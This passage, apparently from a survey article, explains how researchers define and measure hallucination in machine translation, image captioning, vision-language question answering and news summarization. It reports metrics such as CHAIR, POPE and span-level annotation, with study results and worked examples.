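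Detached hallucinations were more common in languages with little training text, while most hallucinations in other languages were oscillatory. The smallest M2M model hallucinated in 6.2 percent of translations out of English and 1.8 percent of translations into English. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained abusive or obscene language, apparently learned from the training data. Hallucination rates were not consistently higher for medical texts than for Wikipedia.

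The team also ran a version of the perturbation test, using misspellings, added tokens and wrong capitals. In languages with plenty of training text, four of the five systems tested, including ChatGPT, produced no hallucinations. Even where text was scarce, the highest average was 0.3 percent. These rates are low partly because the team altered only sentences that every system had translated well. More than 85 percent of the hallucinations they found would also have counted as natural ones under the rules above. In the test by Shi and colleagues, few of the candidates had been unrelated to their source. The team's stricter limit on the second translation probably explains much of the difference.

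The March 2023 version of ChatGPT failed in other ways. It often answered in the wrong language, added text of its own or did not attempt a translation. Given a sentence about the independence of Luxembourg, it replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was English and could not be put into Vietnamese. Given a misspelled passage about sharks, it wrote in Lithuanian that someone needed to translate the passage, then quoted the English with the spelling corrected. It could hardly have corrected "humams" and "Mosb" without using the source, so this was a failure to translate rather than detachment from the source. ChatGPT also produced the older kind of detached output, as when it turned a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin into a Croatian one about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance. In most cases it translated properly when the team asked again.

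The study did not establish how often ChatGPT hallucinated on undisturbed text. The team left ChatGPT out of that part because the method for detecting detached outputs needs access to a model's internal computations, which OpenAI did not provide.

### When the translator is a language model

A conventional translation system can only translate, but a language model has to be instructed to, and its output can violate that instruction while staying close to the source text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, therefore widened the definition of hallucination to any output that departs from the explicit or implicit requirements of either the instruction or the source. They divide hallucinations into instruction detachment, which covers untranslated text and text in the wrong language, and source detachment, which covers invented additions and repetition.

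This includes outputs that earlier researchers would have classified differently. One model's Chinese translation of an English sentence about buying a television box added that the purchase was "on Tmall", a Chinese shopping site. The rest of the translation is correct, so it would hardly count as strongly detached under the 2022 criterion.

Another model was asked to translate "Small arms", followed by two dates, into Japanese, and the researchers recorded its answer as Chinese. By their definition, an accurate translation can be a hallucination if it is in the wrong language. This is a poor example, though, because Japanese writes "small arms" and the dates with the same characters as Chinese, so the answer would pass as correct Japanese.

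There is some evidence that such failures have a distinct cause. *Finding the Translation Switch* sorts hallucinations into irrelevant, untranslated and repetitive outputs.

The 2026 paper also describes case studies in which Gemma 2, a small Google model, chatted about a sentence or continued it instead of translating it. Strengthening a single internal feature, which the researchers associate with starting a translation, made the model translate properly. A few case studies cannot show how general this is, but they fit the view that the model had failed to start the task rather than lost track of the source.

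Wu and colleagues had four language models from 2024 and 2025 translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other models judged the 16 million outputs, and linguists checked the candidates on which at least two judges agreed, leaving 5,435 hallucinations. That is about one in 3,000 outputs, a rough minimum, since the judges may have missed some. The researchers then had 17 models translate the source sentences of those hallucinations, and the models' hallucination rates ranged from 33 to 84 percent. Each sentence had already led at least one model to hallucinate, so these rates are as poor a guide to ordinary use as the 9 percent of 2022. On test sets built from older systems' failures, leading models had rates near zero.

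Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) measured hallucination rates on unselected text in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They translated about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. A separate program rated each translation's similarity in meaning to its source from 1 to 5, and they counted any translation rated 2.5 or less as a hallucination. ALMA-7B-R, a language model adapted for translation, hallucinated in 0.127 percent of cases, and NLLB-3.3B, a conventional multilingual system, in 1.743 percent.

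The fourteenfold difference comes mostly from Chinese, which accounted for 93 percent of the conventional system's hallucinations. In Russian the two systems were close, with 252 hallucinations against 196. The rate also depends heavily on the cutoff. Counting ratings up to 3 raises the language model's rate from 0.127 to 1.067 percent. Between 58 and 86 percent of the language model's hallucinations, depending on the language, were oscillatory, so moving to language models did not eliminate repetition.

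Tang and colleagues then trained the language model to prefer repaired translations to its own hallucinated ones. This cut the hallucination rate by 96 percent, to 0.005 percent. With the looser cutoff, the rate fell by 75 percent. These figures may overstate the improvement because the program that rated the translations had also selected the training examples, but a separate check for repetition confirmed that there was an improvement.

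Researchers have also included less severe errors in their scales of hallucination. Dale, Voita and colleagues, in *HalOmi*, a collection of annotated translations in 18 directions, define hallucinations as translations with information "completely unrelated to the input" and treat omissions separately. Yet their labels, as *OTTAWA* (2024) describes them, range from no hallucination through small and partial to full. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala into English, takes the terms "strongly detached" and "fully detached" from the earlier work. It classes swapped names and altered numbers as strong detachment, although Guerreiro and colleagues had introduced their criterion partly to exclude wrong names.

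Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, extend the scale to milder cases. They work for Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, and prefer the broader term "overgeneration", with "confabulation" for invented content. Their detached class includes refusals, such as a model's apology for not translating a sentence with a swear word in it. They add a minimally detached class for translations that are largely correct but contain a couple of words with no basis in the source. In their example, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, and the Dutch translation adds North Korea. The guess may well be right, but the translation is still unfaithful. Vasileva and Sim accept that some additions are good translation, such as spelling out an acronym for readers who would not know it, but a program that looks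 for words without a counterpart in the source will tend to flag those too.

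## Image captions that name objects not in the picture

Researchers can align a translation with its source token by token, but they can't do this with a caption and a picture, because the picture contains no words. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) instead reduced both the picture and the caption to lists of objects. They count a caption as hallucinating if it names an object that the picture does not contain. This is a test of faithfulness, with the picture as the source.

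In the researchers' opening example, a captioning system called Neural Baby Talk described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there was no bench in the picture. They did not count omissions as hallucinations, because a caption is a summary and need not mention everything in the scene.

### How CHAIR counts objects

The researchers called their measure CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It depends on COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled 80 kinds of object, such as people, dogs and dining tables. People also wrote captions for the photographs.

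1. Split the machine's caption into words and turn plurals into singulars.
2. Look up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 classes. "Player", for example, becomes "person". Ignore words that match no class, and treat compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
3. List the objects in the human captions in the same way, and add the labels of the outlined objects.
4. Count every object in the machine's caption that is missing from this combined list as a hallucination.

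Rohrbach and colleagues needed both kinds of annotation because CHAIR overcounted hallucinations with either kind alone. The outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "table". The human captions often leave out clearly visible objects.

The results go into two rates, one per object instance and one per sentence:

CHAIR-i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

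CHAIR-s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The caption about the woman mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, one of which is not in the picture, so its CHAIR-i is 1/3 and its CHAIR-s is 1. If ten captions contain 30 object mentions, and 4 of those mentions, spread across 3 captions, are hallucinated, CHAIR-i is 4/30, or 13.3 percent, and CHAIR-s is 3/10, or 30 percent. If the same 4 mentions were in 4 different captions, CHAIR-s would be 40 percent and CHAIR-i would not change.

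CHAIR-s also tends to rise with the number of objects a caption mentions, just as a long answer is more likely than a short one to contain a false claim. The labels are also worth checking when comparing scores across papers, because *OPERA* (2023), which presents a method for reducing hallucination, prints the two CHAIR formulas under each other's names.

### Caption scores and training

Developers of captioning systems had relied on automatic scores such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, which measure how similar a caption is to human captions of the same picture. A wrong word lowers these scores, but enough right words can offset it. The caption with the invented bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while another system's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", got 0.54.

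Rohrbach and colleagues tested a range of captioning systems on a standard COCO test set and found that between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system. Systems with better standard scores usually hallucinated less, but several of the exceptions had been trained directly to raise their CIDEr score, whereas ordinary training teaches a system to predict the next word of a human caption.

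| System | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | CHAIR-s (%), ordinary training | CHAIR-s (%), trained for CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

CIDEr rose for all five systems. The proportion of captions with a hallucination (CHAIR-s) rose for three of them, including by more than half for TopDown, stayed the same for one and fell for one. By contrast, when a system was trained to produce captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3 and its CHAIR-s fell from 10.7 to 8.2 percent.

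The researchers also measured how well each standard score correlated with the absence of hallucination in individual captions. For the FC system, the correlation was 0.32 for SPICE and about 0.25 for the other two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a separate test, paid workers rated captions of 500 pictures. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with their ratings, and adding CHAIR-i raised this to 0.322. The increase suggests that people dislike captions that name objects not in the picture, but CHAIR-i explains only a little more of their ratings than CIDEr alone.

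### Objects that usually go together

Furniture accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the hallucinated objects, and for nearly every system the most common one was the dining table. Hallucinated tables tended to follow words such as "sitting" and "top", as in "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". CHAIR may have produced some of these cases, since it labels every table a "dining table" and would count a real side table as a hallucination if no annotator had mentioned it. But other objects followed the same pattern. "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and pictures of cats led to invented laptops.

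To find out whether the systems were misreading the picture or relying on which words usually follow others, the researchers trained two simple models for comparison. One predicts objects from the picture alone, and the image consistency of an error is the probability that this model assigns to the wrong object. The other predicts the next word from the preceding words alone. If the wrong word ranks *R*th among its predictions, the language consistency of the error is 1/*R*.

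In one example, a system captioned a picture "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The top predictions of the model given only the picture were "bowl", "broccoli", "carrot" and "dining table". The model given only the words ranked "fork" first, so the language consistency is 1.

The researchers then removed parts of the TopDown system one at a time. Without its attention mechanism, which lets it focus on particular regions of the picture, CHAIR-s rose from 10.8 to 14.2 percent. When they also removed information about where things are in the picture, it rose to 25.7 percent. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors fitted the language model rather than the image model. One system's errors also shifted during training from fitting the language model better to fitting the image model better, so it seems to have learned to write fluently before it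 learned to use the picture.

An invented object can also affect the rest of the caption. When the researchers prevented TopDown from writing the names of absent objects, the words after that point changed 47.3 percent of the time. In one case, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" became "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". The first caption had the higher CIDEr score, even though there was no cat in the picture.

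### What an object list leaves out

CHAIR would accept "three brown dogs under a bench" for a picture of one black dog on a bench, because it checks only that there is a dog and a bench. It does not check colours, numbers or positions, or any objects outside the 80 classes. In one example from *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a caption mentioned a nun and some bread that were not in the picture, and CHAIR flagged neither.

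When annotators miss an object, CHAIR counts a caption that correctly names it as a hallucination. The metric also makes no allowance for hedging, so "possibly a Frisbee" counts the same as "a Frisbee". A system can improve its score by saying less, because a caption that names none of the 80 object classes has no hallucinations under this metric.

ALOHa removes the fixed list. A language model extracts the objects from the machine's caption and from the human captions, skipping any that the machine's caption marks as uncertain. The objects from the human captions, plus any that an object detector finds in the picture, form the reference list. Another program rates how similar two phrases are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and ALOHa pairs the caption's objects with reference objects to maximize the total similarity. The lowest rating among the caption's objects becomes the score for the whole caption.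 If the picture shows a dog, "wolf" lowers the score less than "potato" does. Attributes also affect the score somewhat, because "purple shirt" is a poor match for "white shirt".

On 400 captions in which experts had marked the errors, ALOHa identified a hallucinated object in 20.3 percent of the captions that had errors, and CHAIR did so in 6.7 percent. Both figures are low, partly because the errors included wrong verbs and relations. On a test made by replacing COCO objects in captions with similar ones, CHAIR scored 79 percent and ALOHa 40 percent. When Petryk and colleagues built the same kind of test with objects from outside COCO, ALOHa scored 45.2 percent and CHAIR 14.4 percent. CHAIR's fixed list of objects is hard to outperform when the objects are on it. ALOHa matches objects by similarity of meaning, which causes other errors. For example, it missed an invented electric guitar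 because the human captions mentioned an acoustic one.

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, used a different test, called OpenCHAIR. According to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, they used an image generator to make pictures for captions that mention a wide variety of objects, and a language model is used to classify which objects in a new caption are hallucinated. According to *AdaIAT* (2026), the model can also label an object "uncertain", and uncertain objects are left out of the calculation. If 4 of 30 objects were labelled hallucinated, 20 real and 6 uncertain, the rate would be 4/24, or 16.7 percent.

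Ji and colleagues count unverifiable objects as extrinsic hallucinations, so under their definition the 6 uncertain objects could raise the rate to as much as 10/30.

*OVFact* (2025) also uses no fixed list. It measures both how much of the picture a caption covers and how much the caption adds that is not in the picture, so a caption that says almost nothing can no longer get a perfect score.

### Yes-or-no questions

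By 2023 researchers were testing vision-language models, which join an image-processing network to a language model and can answer questions about a picture as well as describe it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reported that CHAIR scores for these models depended heavily on the instruction. LLaVA, one of the models tested, had a CHAIR-s of 32.7 percent when told to "generate a short caption of the image". When it was told to "provide a brief description of the given image", its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average and CHAIR-s rose to 62.7 percent. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions were only about nine words long.

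Li and colleagues therefore replaced the caption with a series of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" They called the method POPE, for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. They chose 500 COCO pictures and asked six questions about each, three about objects that were there and three about objects that were not. They selected the absent objects in three ways:

- at random;
- from the objects that are most common in the whole collection;
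- from the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, which they called the adversarial setting.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7 percent of the questions correctly when the absent objects were random, 81.4 percent when they were common and 74.4 percent in the adversarial setting. This drop agrees with what Rohrbach and colleagues found about cats and laptops. At the other extreme, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to nearly every question, and LLaVA did so at least 95 percent of the time.

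The main POPE score, F1, largely obscures this failure. It combines precision, the proportion of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the proportion of present objects for which the model answers "yes". A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7 percent, close to LLaVA's 67.0 in the adversarial setting. A model that always said "no" would have an F1 of zero, even though it would never affirm an absent object.

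A model writing a caption chooses which objects to mention, and CHAIR does not penalize it for leaving some out. POPE asks about objects that the researchers chose. Half of its questions are about objects that are in the image, so it also tests whether the model recognizes what is there, and a wrong "no" lowers the score.

InstructBLIP's results diverged widely. Only 2.6 percent of the objects in its short captions were hallucinated, but its adversarial scores imply that it answered "yes" to about 45 percent of the questions about absent objects. Its captions averaged 8.5 words and rarely named the absent objects that it would have confirmed if asked.

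Li and colleagues checked whether the models' answers matched their captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and its captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no". Another model, MiniGPT-4, answered "yes" for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned, and its captions mentioned 5 of the 1,445 objects for which it answered "no". So the models generally confirm the objects their captions mention, but the 45 percent suggests that their captions would not mention every object they confirm.

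*THRONE* (2024) calls hallucinations in free descriptions Type I and those in answers to specific questions Type II. It reports that the POPE test underestimates Type II hallucinations, and it introduces a completed version of the test. It also describes a change to the training data that greatly reduced Type I hallucinations, while performance on Type II stayed the same or improved.

Yes-or-no questions can easily be extended to cover more than whether an object is present. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, and MME-Hall covers existence, number, position and colour, according to *Generate, but Verify* (2025). Scoring the responses still requires reliable reference answers, so missing annotations remain a problem. To avoid human annotation, Li and colleagues had a program label the objects. The same MiniGPT-4 model's F1 in the adversarial setting then fell from 71.4 to 62.7,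 which they attributed to the program's finer labels.

These scores are for models from 2023, but the measures are still in use. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports that its method lowered CHAIR-s from 20.4 to 14.6 percent for a later version of LLaVA, also from 2023. *VIGOR* (2026) applies CHAIR to models that are not limited to generating captions from left to right. It gives results at two output lengths, 64 and 512, which helps readers avoid mistaking differences in length for differences in accuracy.

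### Misreading the picture or ignoring it

A wrong "yes" does not show why the model gave it. In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate two causes. They call it "language hallucination" when a model draws a conclusion from what it already knows or assumes, without relevant visual input, and "visual illusion" when it misinterprets what the picture shows.

Their test has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps, video frames and famous optical illusions. Editors altered 181 of the images to change the correct answer. Some questions make no sense without a picture, such as whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one. A model may already know the answer to others, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and the researchers also asked the models these questions without an image.

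They then compared the answers to the same question. In one case they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, had answered correctly without the map. With the altered map it gave the same answer, which was based on Delaware's real position in the north and was now wrong. They classified this as language hallucination. If the model had changed its answer and still been wrong, they would have classified the error as visual illusion.

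GPT-4V answered only 31.4 percent of the questions correctly for every version of the image. Random guessing scored 15.6 percent, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower. The researchers attributed 22 percent of GPT-4V's failures to language hallucination and 46 percent to visual illusion, and put the remaining 32 percent in a mixed or uncertain category.

The share of errors classed as visual illusions is probably too high. If a question depends on the picture and the model gets the original picture wrong, the error counts as a visual illusion, even if the model was only repeating a common assumption. An answer of "uncertain" about a picture also counts as one, though giving that answer is not misperceiving the picture. The rules treat "uncertain" as correct only when there is no image.

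### Describing an image that is not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that assume an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any image to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered as though they could see the image more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90 to 100 percent for most models.

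The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When the researchers asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. In another experiment, they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt that falsely stated there was one attachment. Diseases outnumbered normal findings, and urgent ones such as heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common.

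Asadi and colleagues define the mirage effect as describing visual input that does not exist, without any sign of doubt, but their measure is slightly broader. They had GPT-5 check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other answer as a mirage. A bare "fiddle-leaf fig" would count even though it describes nothing. They noted that the effect was less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces than in the programming interfaces used for the tests, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

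Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They use "hallucination" for unsupported details added within a legitimate task, such as an extra object in a description of a real picture, and "mirage" for cases where the model invents the picture itself. Other definitions do not require this distinction. Guan and colleagues define language hallucination as a conclusion drawn without visual input, which covers most mirages.

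The more important difference is that a mirage can be correct. When a chest X-ray was missing, GPT-5 still wrote a report finding no acute abnormality. That may well be true of a patient whose X-ray failed to upload, but the model had no basis for it.

On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored human radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, apparently by exploiting patterns in the wording. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are based on the picture.

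When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. However, they also changed the prompt by asking for a written reason, and they did not examine the model's internal workings.

Since a model can ignore an attached image, *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the idea to questions that include one. It labels an answer as mirage-like by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. The paper calls this label a proxy. The two answers can match even when the model used the image. For example, a model may answer that the lungs are clear when it has no X-ray, then give the same answer because a real X-ray shows clear lungs.

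Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use "mirage" for confident answers given without relevant visual evidence, including answers given when the picture is unrelated to the question. They tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 percent. A separate program reduced the rate to 7.5 percent by checking whether the question and the image belonged together and withholding the answer if they did not.

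*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a way to train the models themselves to withhold such answers. The training eliminated mirages for blank images. The remaining mirages occurred when the models were given a real image of the right kind but not the correct one, such as a scan of a different patient. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when given the correct image.

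## Summaries that add what the article does not say

An article and its summary are both text, unlike a picture and its caption, so annotators can mark the exact words in the summary that the article does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses such marks to define hallucination in abstractive summaries, which a system writes in its own words rather than copying sentences from the article. Under this definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the article does not support at least one span (a run of one or more words) in it. Paraphrases of the article and anything a reader can infer from it do not count.

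### One article and three summaries

Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that the article does not contain. Suppose a news article reads: "A ferry from Dover to Calais broke down on Monday. The crew restarted the engine after two hours, and all 300 passengers arrived safely." Three systems might summarize it as follows.

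| Summary | Compared with the article | Compared with the world | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ferry from Calais to Dover broke down on Monday. | Contradicts it | False, if the article is right | Intrinsic |
| A ferry to the Belgian port of Calais broke down on Monday. | Adds to it | False | Extrinsic |
| A ferry to the French port of Calais broke down on Monday. | Adds to it | True | Extrinsic |

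The last two summaries differ in a single word, and nothing in the article shows whether "French" or "Belgian" is correct. An annotator who has only the article must treat both words as unsupported, so the true summary also counts as a hallucination. The annotator would need a map to tell which summary is true. Maynez and colleagues call a true but unsupported statement a factual hallucination.

Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, but their definition does not distinguish between these two summaries either if the article is the only reference. In their example of a summary about a company's earnings, they treat the article as complete. Doing the same here would make both additions false.

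Many later authors define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, a slight change from the original meaning. A BBC article in the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues noted only that the article does not confirm whether Khan had been mayor, but they classed the error as intrinsic because it misuses terms from the article. Under the later definition, the same error is extrinsic.

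An intrinsic hallucination can be true. In another of their examples, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president but gives no basis for inferring that he holds it, so a journalist who writes "President Obama" has produced an intrinsic hallucination.

### Five hundred BBC articles

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) presented in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* Each article opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the same journalist, which they removed and used as the reference summary. The remaining articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 36 percent of the words in the summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17 percent in similar collections from CNN and the Daily Mail, so a system cannot do well on XSum by copying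 from the article.

Maynez and colleagues took 500 of these articles and compared the journalists' sentences with summaries by four systems. PtGen is a recurrent network, which processes one word after another and can copy words from the article. TConvS2S is a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together and also receives information about the article's topics. TranS2S is a Transformer trained only on XSum. BERTS2S is also a Transformer but starts from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of other text.

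Three trained annotators assessed each of the 2,500 summaries. They ignored the summary's quality, marked every span that was unfaithful to the article and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the machine summaries with hallucinations were true. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each system.

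| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Either type, but true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked | not checked |

These rates count a summary only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. They average about 77 percent across the four systems. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries, or 93 percent, apparently because it included every summary with any marked hallucination. Annotators evidently disagreed about many individual words.

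Hallucination rates also depend on the choice of articles. Ji and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Falke and colleagues that found hallucinations in 25 percent of leading systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where copying works better.

Researchers still use both sets of annotations. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, includes them among its tests, with 1,250 items from the XSum study. The model reads an article and a summary and answers whether the article directly supports the summary. In the example about the French port of Calais, the right answer would be no.

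Maynez and colleagues concluded that more than 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which is slightly too high for BERTS2S. Of its summaries, 64.1 percent had an extrinsic hallucination, and 6.6 percent of all its summaries had one but were still true, so about one in ten of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations was true. For PtGen, the proportion was about one in thirty.

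The study probably undercounts true additions, because an addition counted as true only if all three annotators judged the whole summary true. A fifth system, which the researchers excluded for its poor automatic scores, correctly added that the London election was in 2016. But it also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin, so the summary as a whole was false and the correct year would not have counted.

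### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues considered hallucinated additions acceptable if they improve a summary and agree with both the article and background knowledge, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus on this. They gave the example of a sports report, which is more engaging if the writer understands the game.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, made a fuller case for true additions. One of their examples is an article that quotes a "Mr Juncker" on asylum seekers. A summary by BART, another model pretrained on a large amount of text, called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gave neither his title nor his first name, but both were correct, and they help readers who don't know who he is.

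Cao and colleagues labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles. The articles supported 67.7 percent of them. Another 15.5 percent were true additions, 14.8 percent were additions that were false or that the annotators could not verify, and the remaining 1.9 percent were intrinsic hallucinations. About half of the additions were true, compared with one in ten for BERTS2S in the 2020 study. BART may be a better system, but the 2020 study also judged whole summaries, whereas Cao and colleagues judged individual entities. If a summary added a correct title and a wrong date, the 2020 study would count one false summary, and Cao and colleagues would count one true addition and one false one. Because they labelled only entities, their figures also exclude invented events described in ordinary words.

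Penalizing all additions also has a drawback, because a system can avoid the penalty by copying from the article. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize false entities and used it to discourage a summarization model from producing them. The proportion of factual entities rose from 82.8 to 92.5 percent in the strongest version, while the proportion of true additions stayed about the same. However, these percentages came from the same classifier that was used to train the summarization model.

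The main argument against allowing true additions is that readers cannot tell them from false ones. A program can check fairly easily whether the article supports an entity. In Cao and colleagues' test, searching the article for the entity gave the right answer 92.9 percent of the time, almost the same as their classifier, though they had removed the intrinsic hallucinations, which a search would often miss. Judging whether an addition is true was harder. Only 61 percent of the entities that the classifier labelled as true additions were correctly labelled, and it found only 56 percent of the false ones.

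True additions can also go out of date. Cao and colleagues found signs that BART had learned many of its additions from the XSum articles used for training. Those articles end in 2017, and Juncker was president of the European Commission until 2019. A model that had learned to attach the title to his name could wrongly call him president in a summary of a later article.

Whether a true addition is useful depends on why someone wants the summary. Background information helps a newspaper reader, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what that contract contains, and a true statement about other contracts could mislead. Both teams still called true additions hallucinations, and disputed only the assumption that every hallucination is a fault.

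### When the journalists' summaries count as hallucinations

Hallucinations appeared in 76.9 percent of the journalists' sentences under the span definition, a slightly higher share than in the summaries by BERTS2S and PtGen. The journalists' sentences had a higher rate of extrinsic hallucinations than any system's summaries, but a much lower rate of intrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them.

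Journalists wrote the XSum summaries as introductions, which were never meant to repeat only what the rest of the article contained, so unsupported details in them do not mean the journalists made mistakes. After its introduction, one article begins, "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach". "The incident" is the event reported in the introduction, in which a light aircraft killed a man and a child during an emergency landing. Anyone reading the complete article on the BBC's website would have seen this information. Any details that the rest of the article does not repeat became unsupported only when the researchers separated the introduction from it.

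Most of these reference summaries contain something that the article does not support, which complicates the idea that a system fails when it adds something. Training rewards a system for predicting the words of the reference summary, so a system that adds plausible details is doing what its training examples taught it. But the journalist knew the missing facts, while the system often has to guess. In the 2020 study, the systems learned to add information much better than they learned to add it accurately.

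A hallucination rate based only on support from the article thus ranks BERTS2S above the journalists, though few readers would consider the model more reliable. Other collections besides XSum also have poor references. According to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), people often rate the reference summaries in established collections poorly, including for consistency, and even openly available language models now write better ones. The paper therefore uses summaries by language models, in which annotators have marked the hallucinated spans.

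### Single words in translation

*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) applied the span definition to translation, labelling each token as faithful or hallucinated. In one example, the added word "happily" and the wrong name "Jerry" are both hallucinations, even if the rest of the sentence is correct. Neither word alone would count as a hallucination under the stricter test of detachment.

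Zhou and colleagues did not label omissions, but they did label words that an omission made wrong. If a system translated "this is not a book" as "this is a book", they marked "this is" as hallucinated.

Two systems translated 250 Chinese sentences from patents and texts about COVID-19 into English. Three bilingual annotators marked hallucinated tokens in the translations, and disagreements were settled by majority. Hallucinations made up 18.1 percent of the tokens from a Transformer with no prior training on other text, compared with 11.1 percent from MBART, which had first been trained on text in many languages. The test was deliberately hard, since the systems had been trained mostly on laws, news and subtitles, with only 870 sentence pairs from patents.

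The annotators agreed only moderately about individual tokens, with a kappa of about 0.56. The kappa for the XSum summaries was about 0.8 after the researchers converted those annotations to the same format. Zhou and colleagues thought the annotators had trouble telling hallucinations from ungrammatical translations and understanding the patents' technical language.

In the XSum summaries, between 37.5 and 52.9 percent of tokens were hallucinated, depending on the system. These figures may be too high because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the 2020 annotators often marked an entire summary as hallucinated, including any correct names, when it did not capture the meaning of the article.

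When a system learns from imperfect translations, labels for single tokens let developers ignore the words that seem hallucinated and keep the rest of the sentence, which labels for whole sentences do not allow. In one experiment on patents, Zhou and colleagues used this method to reduce the estimated proportion of hallucinated tokens from 10.0 to 6.4 percent. Discarding whole sentences to which the model assigned low probability reduced it only to 8.3 percent. These estimates come from their own detector.

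### Rates for models of 2025

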